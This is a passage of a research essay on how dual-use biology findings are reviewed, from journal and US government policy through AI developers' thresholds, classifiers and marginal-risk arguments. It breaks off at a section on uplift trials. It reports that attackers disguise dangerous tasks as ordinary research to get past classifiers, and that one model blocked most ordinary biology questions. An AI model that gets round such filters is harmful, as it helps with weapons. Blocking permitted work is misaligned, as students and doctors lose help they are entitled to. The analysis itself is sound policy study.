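In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported that a sick baby had carried bacteria producing a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years. They called it type H and said that existing antitoxins didn't work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them leave out the toxin's genetic sequence until someone developed a countermeasure. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that two experts, one of them an editor of the journal, knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons, though they knew of similar cases in cryptography in the 1980s.

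Casadevall and his co-authors, most of them journal editors, praised the decision as responsible. They also asked how other scientists would get the data to confirm the finding and develop antidotes, who would count as a responsible scientist, and when the secrecy would end.

NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 but didn't receive it until January 2014. Officials wanted to test whether the national antitoxin stockpile would work. An NIH official wrote to Stephen Arnon, who led the California team, that he was ready to "declare defeat" over what might be a serious vulnerability. Other specialists asked for the strain or the sequence after publication but didn't get them. One of them, Andreas Rummel in Germany, suspected that the toxin was only a hybrid of known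 types but couldn't check.

Rummel was right. By December 2014, less than a year after receiving the strain, CDC scientists had found that the toxin combined parts of two known types and that the stockpiled antitoxin neutralised it, as GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reported. The CDC had waited more than twice as long to receive the strain as it took to reach these findings. Susan Maslanka, who led the new study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, and guessed that it might have been weaker. If so, the alarm arose because one product failed in one laboratory's tests, and other laboratories could have discovered this much sooner.

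Most of the delay came from Arnon, who had been withholding the strain for about two years before the papers appeared. The journal's editors said they had expected him to share the strain and data with reputable scientists. But the missing sequence made the claim harder for others to check, and government scientists had to determine the sequence again before publishing it in December 2014.

The decision to withhold the sequence was mostly the authors' own, but readers also had reason to think that the government and security experts supported it. The journal's editorial said a committee from several agencies had reviewed and approved the submission of the manuscripts, and the California department told reporters it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department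 that officials had neither seen the manuscripts nor recommended withholding anything. By the time Korch's letter appeared in May 2014, the California department had already acknowledged its error.

The California department said in its defense that it seldom found anything of national security significance and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. Its caution about the sequence was understandable given what it believed, but its reluctance to share the strain is much harder to defend. Government laboratories needed the strain to test the claim that no antitoxin worked and, if the claim was true, to develop one urgently.

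Paul Keim, who had co-written the article praising the decision, took a more mixed view in 2015. He still thought the journal was right to publish the warning without the sequence. But he said that researchers could have exchanged the sequence confidentially, and that other laboratories could have had the strain sooner, perhaps before publication.

### The 1918 influenza and horsepox papers

A paper can also become more useful to an attacker as viruses become easier to build. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. The NSABB unanimously recommended publishing the work. Satyanarayana (2011), in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, notes that the editor of *Science* would have published the paper even if the board had objected. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published another paper, on how an attacker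 might contaminate the milk supply, after a delay and despite the US health department's opposition.

In January 2018, Canadian scientists published a paper on how they had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the paper made it technically easier to recreate smallpox and that its benefits didn't justify this. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, accepts the concern but concludes that the paper made no major difference to the likelihood of smallpox returning. They disagree about how much easier recreating smallpox had already become before the paper appeared. Scientists had made poliovirus from purchased DNA in 2002, so it was public knowledge that a virus could be made this way.

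Thiel could be right about this paper even if the overall danger is growing as synthetic DNA gets cheaper. An editor who asks only who could use a paper this year will underestimate how many people may eventually be able to use it. But DiEuliis and Gronvall's *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (2018) treats the horsepox dispute partly as an example of how hard it is to predict a discovery's good or bad consequences. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, points to a more basic problem. The horsepox researchers themselves drew attention to the possibility of misuse, yet there was no clear or routine process for weighing it before publication.

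### How often journals refuse or change a paper

Few journals had a written policy on dual-use papers when researchers first counted them. Holtcamp describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, twelve (7.7%) had a written policy, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think that "dual use" meant using two methods of peer review. Policies are now more common, at least at leading journals. Roughly half of the top life-science journals have one, compared with 22% of top AI journals.

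Journals very rarely reject biology papers for security reasons. The *Nature* group received about 74,000 biology papers between 2004 and 2008 and considered 28 of them a dual-use concern, or about one in 2,600. *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* each saw about one such paper a year. Satyanarayana says no journal had rejected a paper on biosecurity grounds by then, but Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, mention one journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax for security reasons.

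Editors worried about a paper usually ask for additions instead of cuts. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, they have almost always published influenza papers like those on H5N1 in full, usually after asking the authors to say more about safety and security, and often with an editorial on the scientific benefits. These additions don't make the findings less useful to an attacker, though they may reassure readers.

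The low numbers don't show that hazardous findings are rare, because some never reach a journal. After the mousepox paper, stories circulated of researchers who had destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published it. Other findings reach a journal without alarming anyone. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner, and military researchers later used it to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that harmed many people in the Vietnam War. Holtcamp thinks it unlikely that anyone would have flagged the thesis, since it had nothing to do with military tactics. Reviewers who look for papers about dangerous organisms would miss this kind of delayed hazard.

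### Preprints and papers on AI models

Researchers can now bypass journal review by posting a paper on a preprint server, which makes it public before peer review. Musunuri and colleagues warn that this removes one of the last chances to catch a hazardous detail, and that nobody can take the detail back once it is public. They want authors to consult experts and the relevant authorities before posting, but this relies on the same authors whom journal review was supposed to check.

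Automated screening is one possible substitute. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested it on 52,713 papers posted to the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They first searched titles and abstracts for terms from government lists of dangerous organisms and activities, which left 2,361 papers. The AI model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria and flagged 232 on at least one.

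If the model had flagged the same proportion of the remaining filtered papers, the total would have been about 550, or 1% of all the preprints. That is more than 25 times the share that worried editors at the *Nature* journals. The servers may carry more hazardous work, the editors may have missed a great deal, or the model may flag too much. The study can't establish which, because no large group of human experts checked the results. The model didn't flag everything, since it gave very low scores to randomly chosen papers that the word search had excluded. But a second AI model gave the filtered papers an average score about one-sixth as high. When GPT-4.1 scored the same papers three times, its scores were consistent enough for even tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria.

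A search for listed terms also finds mainly hazards that governments already know about. Sharma and colleagues concede that it misses relevant papers that use other words. A paper whose result looks harmless until a later discovery makes it dangerous would probably contain none of the listed terms.

AI models for biology widen the gap. Sharma and colleagues say that journals and preprint servers, including bioRxiv, have not meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since generative AI became common. Existing rules mostly cover named pathogens and certain kinds of experiment, but an AI model may design a protein that is on no list. A paper about such a model may also come with code or data that others can use, so editors have to judge what people could do with those files as well as what the text reveals.

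In September 2025 the WHO brought together major publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher to discuss these problems. The WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes current practice as a mix of author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. The participants concluded that journals needed more consistent assessments, more expertise in new fields and better management of sensitive data and code. They also worried about other publication routes, since an author whose paper one journal refuses can often release it elsewhere.

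### The case for reviewing finished work

Reviewers in the mousepox, H5N1 and toxin disputes were judging results that already existed. Holtcamp points out that controlling the spread of a manuscript is virtually impossible once it is written. For H5N1, at least, someone should have raised the question while the researchers were designing the experiments. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the advisory board, says in *H5N1* that the research clearly fell within recognised categories of concern from early on. Government rules on research are now meant to cover the design stage.

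Late attempts at secrecy can also make matters worse. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over a paper advertises it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. They cite a precedent from outside publishing, when American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme. The reviewers were responsible for only part of the attention, because Fouchier had described his virus in alarming terms before the board gave its advice.

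Confidentiality caused different problems. Ehrlich recalls that people who had not read the H5N1 manuscripts criticised the board's work in public, and that some leaks were inaccurate. Board members had promised to keep the discussions secret, so they couldn't correct the errors. In the toxin H case, secrecy kept the evidence from the specialists who could have shown the original assessment was wrong.

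Still, earlier review can't replace a final check. Musunuri and colleagues observe that many concerns become apparent only when researchers write up their findings for release. The mousepox committees had considered the project in advance, but the researchers expected a different result. Toxin H came from a sick baby, not a planned experiment, so there was no research proposal to review. The late review of H5N1 also led the researchers to explain their results more clearly, which changed several members' assessment of the danger.

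Late review is therefore better than none when it can still change what people learn or how soon they learn it, but it is probably worse than none when it draws wide attention to a finding and every detail is released anyway. One expert who reviewed the toxin H research for the journal agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but suggested publishing everything after a year or two, once a countermeasure existed. That would have given the secrecy an end date, but other laboratories would still have needed the strain in the meantime to discover that a countermeasure already existed.

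## How does official research review handle judgements that go out of date?

Government rules let reviewers examine a biology project before the experiments begin and again while the work continues. Journal editors can do neither, so official reviewers should be better able to correct an outdated judgement. The American rules show how far this works in practice, because the government has added to or replaced them four times since 2012.

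### From seven experiments to a list of agents

The American system grew out of a 2004 report by the US National Academies, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee behind it, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, wanted experts to discuss seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out, or at least before full publication. These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it easier to use as a weapon. The committee proposed relying on the local committees that already reviewed genetic engineering, and creating the national advisory board that later judged the H5N1 papers. Its list covered only microbes, and it expected the list to need additions.

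The 2012 policy, which followed the H5N1 dispute, told federal agencies to search the research they funded for projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and might have one of seven listed effects. The 2014 policy assigned the initial review to universities and other research institutions, which, according to the Federal Register (2014), know the work in their own laboratories best. In 2017 a separate framework was added for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. In 2024 the government replaced all of these with one policy, which NIH describes as having two categories: dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The new policy sent more studies to special review, but University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than a proposal from the year before.

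The 2012 definition of dual-use research of concern covered research that, "based on current understanding", could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or products open to direct misuse. A judgement under that definition therefore reflects what was known when it was made. The 2014 policy required institutions to review their risk-reduction plans at least once a year, but they had such plans only for projects they had already identified as worrying. A project they had cleared would normally be reviewed again only if the scientist running it noticed a problem.

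### The policy of July 2026

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for new rules. The White House approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. It ends federal funding for "international research of concern", which includes life science research in countries that the government considers a security concern. It also ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties that make it more dangerous.

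The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research has two parts, and a project must meet both. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
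- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The United States Government allows a project that might meet this definition to go ahead only after a national body has reviewed it and the funding agency is satisfied that the project does not meet the definition.

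Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. The government removed the list of agents but kept a list of seven outcomes that is almost word for word the one from 2012. Those outcomes have changed little in fourteen years, which suggests that a list of effects goes out of date more slowly than a list of organisms.

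An American project similar to the mousepox experiment would have fallen outside the 2012 policy, because neither mousepox nor horsepox was among its 15 agents. Under the 2026 policy, a virus that kills vaccinated mice fits the outcome about vaccines, and reviewers would then have to decide whether it could seriously harm society. The virus threatens only mice, but the policy lists an information hazard as a possible negative effect, and what the result implied about smallpox might qualify.

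However, reviewers would have had to foresee the result. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". Results that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The mousepox researchers and their critics disagreed about whether the result could have been expected, so two honest reviewers could have given opposite answers.

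### Computational research

The funding ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. This exemption includes developing models and software and using them to design new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to use such work to make or modify a dangerous agent. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged institutions to oversee hazardous computational models voluntarily.

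Under the White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research, its science office is to convene a group from several agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no power to approve or stop anything and sets no date for it to report. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* nevertheless presents the group as an oversight body that will review how people develop and use the technology.

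The US government relies on stopping a dangerous design when someone tries to make it. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, NIH announced on 13 November 2026 that by July 2027 the scientists it funds must buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that meet a national screening policy. In June 2026, technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online DNA orders. A screener can catch a known dangerous sequence but has nothing to inspect when the hazard is an idea or explanation.

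### Who reviews a project, and when

Before applying for federal money, the scientist leading a project must decide whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirm the answer in writing. They have to consider informational risks as well as biological and physical ones. An official at the institution then certifies the application.

If the work might qualify, the scientist and an institutional committee write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to prevent any prohibited outcome. The plan can also include tighter computer security, limits on access to the laboratory, and telling journal publishers before submitting a manuscript.

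The national review body then examines the project. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, law enforcement and ethics, among other fields. Intelligence agencies can contribute what they know, help that the mousepox authors and editors didn't have. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 for urgent cases, and the funding agency then decides.

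An institutional committee needs only five members with relevant expertise. Greene and colleagues' figures show that the verdict of a committee this size can depend on who sits on it.

Most projects will never reach the national body because the scientist has answered "no". The agency has to check these answers too, and the national body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of them each year. These audits could provide some of the missing evidence on work that people considered harmless, but under the policy auditors check only compliance.

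Much of this is not yet in operation. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. The Harvard Medical School list, which includes an NIH notice dated 16 November, still shows the guidance as pending, and no agency appears to have published any by early December. The projects NIH has already flagged remain on hold until both the guidance and the national body are in place.

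### When results or circumstances change

On paper, scientists with federal funding have a strong duty to reassess their work. They must evaluate it continuously, including work that never went to the national body. If it begins to look like it might be dangerous gain-of-function research, they should halt it, analyse the risks with the institutional committee and inform the agency. If it may actually meet the prohibited definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

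Leaders of projects that the national body has reviewed have a broader duty. They should stop if "the research or context changes" in a way that increases the risk. The policy doesn't define "context", but the word could reasonably include another laboratory's discovery or a fall in the price of equipment. The institutional committee must also check these projects at least once a year. The leaders or the committee could therefore notice a delayed hazard during a project even if the project's own results are unsurprising.

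The 2026 policy relies mainly on the scientist in charge to notice the change. That person knows the project's results better than anyone but, like McMillan and Abelson in 1940, may not connect them with work on another question. The policy doesn't assign anyone to follow other fields and tell scientists when an old assumption has failed.

A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected danger can lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. This gives scientists a reason to watch for such dangers, but it may also make it harder for them to admit that they recognised one late, because reporting it could reveal that the work should have stopped months earlier.

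These duties apply to proposed and ongoing research, so nobody has to reassess a project after it ends. The policy asks authors to describe their precautions if a journal requests this, and suggests that editors consider stricter review for relevant manuscripts, but it contains no procedure for papers already in print. The 2004 proposals and the policies that followed also covered only experiments, funded projects and manuscripts, so none of them apply to a finding that becomes dangerous ten years after publication.

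The government will review the policy at least every four years, taking new technology into account. These reviews can update the rules for future projects without requiring anyone to reassess past judgements. A rule change did lead many scientists to reassess their work in 2025, when NIH told everyone it funded to check their ongoing research against the executive order's definition, according to the University of Maine. They had to do this because the definition had changed, whether or not anyone had learned anything new about the research.

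### Lists or broad tests of risk

A list of named agents is easy to apply, because two scientists who consult it will usually agree on whether their organism is there. But both a list and a fixed description of the worst pathogens reflect what officials feared when they wrote them. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that government advisers wanted to extend special review beyond pathogens with a high death rate, because Covid devastated the world even though it kills only a small share of the people it infects.

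The advisers began discussing reforms to the rules in January 2020, then paused to work on the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). The resulting policy came out in May 2024 with a start date of May 2025, more than five years after the discussions began. Wolinetz (2024) told a US Senate committee that oversight has to be flexible because policy seldom moves as quickly as science.

A broad test can cover a new organism without waiting for officials to add it to a list, but scientists may not be able to tell in advance what the test covers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has pressed for tighter controls for more than a decade, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says the possible ways of applying the 2026 policy "range from too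 permissive to too restrictive".

Other critics object mainly to the restrictions. Biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, quoted by 虎嗅网, says the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's broadly defined categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. By contrast, experts cited by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had judged the restrictions in force before the 2024 policy "insufficient to ensure safety and security".

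The United States Government defends the new policy as a single clear standard replacing several "complex and subjective" ones. One policy is simpler than four, but reviewers still have to decide what could seriously harm society, and the experts in Greene and colleagues' study disagreed widely on questions of this kind. The delay in publishing agency guidance matters because guidance with worked examples might narrow these differences.

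The broad test is the better starting point for delayed hazards because it doesn't depend on someone having already named the danger. But it still has gaps. Neither the 2026 policy nor a list of pathogens would have covered Arthur Galston's thesis, which was about chemicals, not a biological agent.

### How well the reviews work

There is little public evidence on how well any of these reviews work. Under the 2017 framework, officials sent only a handful of projects to the special committee in the first five years. By contrast, 虎嗅网 reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025 because they might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. About half involved tuberculosis, which critics point out spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

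One figure counts full reviews and the other counts precautionary pauses, but the gap between them still suggests that the number of projects flagged depends heavily on how officials write and apply the rules. The danger of American biology research can't have risen fast enough to explain it. Neither figure shows how often the reviewers were right. A pause may have prevented harm or only delayed a useful treatment, and nobody has published a count of dangerous projects that reviewers cleared.

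Infectious disease and biosafety experts told Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat illness. These are informed opinions about a policy that has barely started, and they can't replace measurements of how it performs.

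### The Dual-Use Quickscan

Some of the difficulty comes earlier, when scientists don't think about misuse at all. To help them consider it, the Netherlands Biosecurity Office created the Dual-Use Quickscan, a free online questionnaire that it described in a 2021 article. The fifteen yes-or-no questions, taken from existing international guidance, cover the characteristics of the biological agent, the knowledge and technology connected with it, and the consequences of misuse. The result gives researchers working with microbes an indication of their project's dual-use potential, which they can discuss with a safety adviser.

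The questionnaire would suit the many scientists in the *Unmet Expectations* survey who seldom considered information risks, because it takes little time and doesn't require them to know the policy literature. Its designers also intended researchers to use it periodically. Anyone who keeps their old answers can see which part of the judgement has gone out of date by checking where a "no" has become a "yes".

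But researchers can answer only from what they know. Someone unaware of a discovery in another field will give the same answer as last year, however much the risk has changed. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close a missing piece is, so researchers may answer "no" both for a method that nobody expects for decades and for one that a rival laboratory is about to publish. And because the questions come from existing guidance, they focus mainly on dangers that experts have already described.

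### Why this doesn't carry over to AI outputs

Research review is designed for a small number of projects and plenty of time. An AI model answers millions of questions a day, and each user expects a reply within seconds or minutes. Suppose a developer's model gives ten million answers a day and an automatic filter picks out one in 100,000, or 100 a day, for expert review. If each review took the 90 days that the national body has for a project, 9,000 cases would be under review at any time. At the 30-day pace for urgent projects, there would be 3,000.

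The reviewers would also know much less about each case. A grant application names the people involved and explains the purpose, methods and expected results. A question to a model may be a single sentence from someone the developer can't identify, who may want the answer for a thesis, a product or an attack. Reviewers would find it hard to weigh benefits against risks without knowing what the answer is for.

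Funding lets the government enforce conditions on scientists in a way that a developer can't with its users. An agency can demand a yearly report and withdraw its money if the scientist doesn't comply. A developer can close an account, but the former user keeps the answer. There is also no experiment to halt when the context changes, because the process ended with the model's reply. The user may be the only person who connects that reply with a later discovery, and has no duty to tell anyone.

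## How do AI developers judge the danger of a single answer?

AI developers can't have people review every answer, and employees read almost no answers before users see them, so developers judge danger at two levels. Before they release a model, they test what it could help people do and compare the results with published thresholds. After release, written rules, the model's training and automatic filters control what it tells each user. The thresholds determine how strict the filters need to be.

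### Thresholds for a whole model

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. These policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless its developer takes new precautions.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new kind of weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

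Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at the critical level for these weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for help that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds called High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High biological abilities needs tighter security and, if people outside the company will use it, safeguards against misuse. When the framework came out, OpenAI had not specified what it would do at the Critical level. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a new model.

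These judgments are often uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty.

A company can only set thresholds for dangers it can describe. Google bases its critical levels on "the main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. A path that depends on a discovery nobody has made is hard to foresee, so a model could stay below every threshold and still give an answer that later proves dangerous. A model above a threshold will still give mostly harmless answers, so developers need another way to judge each answer.

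### Filters for a single answer

A usage policy states what customers may use a model for. Training makes the model tend to follow the developer's rules when it answers. Separate AI models called classifiers then check the conversation for forbidden material. In a plan from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, one classifier examines the user's question and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can intervene before the answer is complete.

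Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strict biology and cybersecurity filters and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser filters and is open only to vetted users. When a classifier flags a question put to Fable 5, the system passes the question to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A classifier has little information to work with. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. For this reason, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. That was safer than judging each question separately, but it shut out students, doctors and most biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of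 biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The company still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

The change reduced false alarms, but some answers the filters now allow could turn out to be delayed hazards. Nobody can estimate how many from the 85% figure, because it counts blocks, not dangerous answers. Anthropic can tighten the filters again if it learns of a new danger, but the tighter filters will affect only future answers.

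The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. This isn't evidence that any contractor misused a model, but Anthropic's case for releasing models above CB-1 relies on these filters running.

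### From judging the request to judging the output

Developers used to train models mainly to recognise harmful requests. The model answered in full if a request seemed acceptable and refused if it didn't. This works poorly for dual-use questions, because a student and an attacker can ask for the same thing in the same words.

OpenAI changed its method in August 2025 with the release of GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the new approach, which trains the model on whether its answer is safe rather than whether the user seems to have bad intentions. During training, each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, and the reward is their product.

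In an invented example with scores between 0 and 1, a full answer to a sensitive question might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general explanation that leaves out the hazardous detail might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to explain what it safely can. In OpenAI's own tests, models trained this way were safer on dual-use questions and more helpful, and their remaining mistakes were less serious.

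The text of an answer is a better basis for judging delayed hazards than the user's intention, which is invisible and may change after the conversation. A reviewer can examine the same text again later. But the safety score still reflects what the people who wrote the scoring rules knew at the time. If a harmless detail becomes dangerous next year, the model will have learned from hundreds of examples that giving it is fine, and will keep giving it until someone retrains the model or adds a filter.

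### What counts as already available

All three companies consider what people could do without the model, but they don't all use the same baseline, and each uses more than one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide whether a model has reached a threshold by comparing it with a world that has weaker AI or none. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. For CB-2, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google measures the added harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI". None of these baselines changes when a competitor releases a new model.

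The companies consider more recent models when they decide what to do about a model that has reached a threshold. Google looks at the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company can therefore find a model dangerous when judged against a world without generative AI, and still release it because similar models are already public.

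Similarly, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Availability also affects which dangers OpenAI tracks, because one of its five criteria for tracking a risk is that it must be "net new".

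Anthropic allows itself to justify going ahead partly by its small share of a high industry-wide risk, but it must then publish an analysis of its competitors' models and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total.

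These provisions apply to whole models. Anthropic and Google give no comparable test for a single answer, so it is unclear under their frameworks whether a fact counts as available if it is on the first page of web search results, in an old library book or only in the answers of a rival's model.

Some assumptions about the baseline concern physical access rather than information. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier to misuse, though not an absolute one. If that barrier weakens, the same answer adds more risk even if no competing model changes.

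### Five small steps

A developer that compares each model with whatever was available just before it may never see a large increase in danger. Suppose it allows each release to raise the chance of some disaster by up to 10%, and five releases in a row each raise the chance by 5%. Every release passes, but the increases compound. After five releases, the chance is about 28% higher than at the start (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28), an increase nearly three times the limit for one release.

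If the baseline were fixed before the first release, the second model would already exceed the 10% limit, because two 5% increases compound to 10.25%. Five releases that each added just under 10% would compound to a total increase of about 61%.

The total increase is the same if five companies release one model each. Each company could truthfully report adding only 5% to what was already available. Measuring against a fixed baseline would show the whole increase, but it would also make the fifth company responsible for what the other four had done. If only the fifth company withheld its model, the total would still rise by about 22%.

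The system cards that developers publish with new models contain comparisons of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic noted that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier set by the company's more capable models. In July it rated the risk of Claude Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions as low, partly because of a comparison with Fable 5. Each comparison is reasonable on its own, and for weapons the company also checks models against fixed thresholds.

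A fixed threshold helps only if developers can tell when a model has crossed it. In November 2026, Anthropic had expert teams attempt demanding scientific tasks with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. The increase is about 79%, though the models belong to different product lines. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below the CB-2 threshold. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which findings were new or important.

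Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed it. "The frog continues to boil," he writes, and he doubts that the method will give advance warning of the model that makes the difference. He is right to ask for a number, because without one reviewers are likely to compare each result with the last, which brings back the moving baseline.

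The thresholds can also change. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. Its current CB-2 threshold, which it revised in May 2026, is about replacing scarce experts. The revision may well describe the danger better, but "below the threshold" no longer means what it did in 2025, and a reader who sees that result in both years could wrongly conclude that the models had made no progress.

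### The dispute over marginal risk

The usual argument for judging answers by marginal risk concerns facts that anyone can look up. Refusing to explain something in a standard textbook delays an attacker by a few minutes but denies thousands of students and nurses a useful answer. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports this. The company had been blocking so much ordinary biology that it removed most of the blocks within about two months.

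In another argument about whole models, Anthropic says the world could become more dangerous if one careful developer stops while the others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

But every company can make this argument about its rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to researchers who publish because a rival soon will, described earlier, applies equally to a developer that points to a rival's model. Google partly concedes this when it writes that some of its precautions will have little social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

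Marginal risk is a reasonable test for a single answer that repeats old public knowledge. A textbook fact was public before language models existed, and refusing to repeat it doesn't make it secret again. The test works poorly for a series of models, because some kinds of help may be available only from the same developer's previous model. If the developer counts that help as part of the baseline, it can use each release to justify the next.

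Anthropic limits the erosion by promising to keep some precautions whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists these precautions, which include classifiers and access controls for models that reach the company's weapons thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also assesses both absolute and marginal risk, and Mowshowitz welcomes this in *Anthropic Risk Report*. With both assessments, readers can tell whether a model seems safe because it does little harm or because other models do as much.

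### Controlled trials of AI help

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

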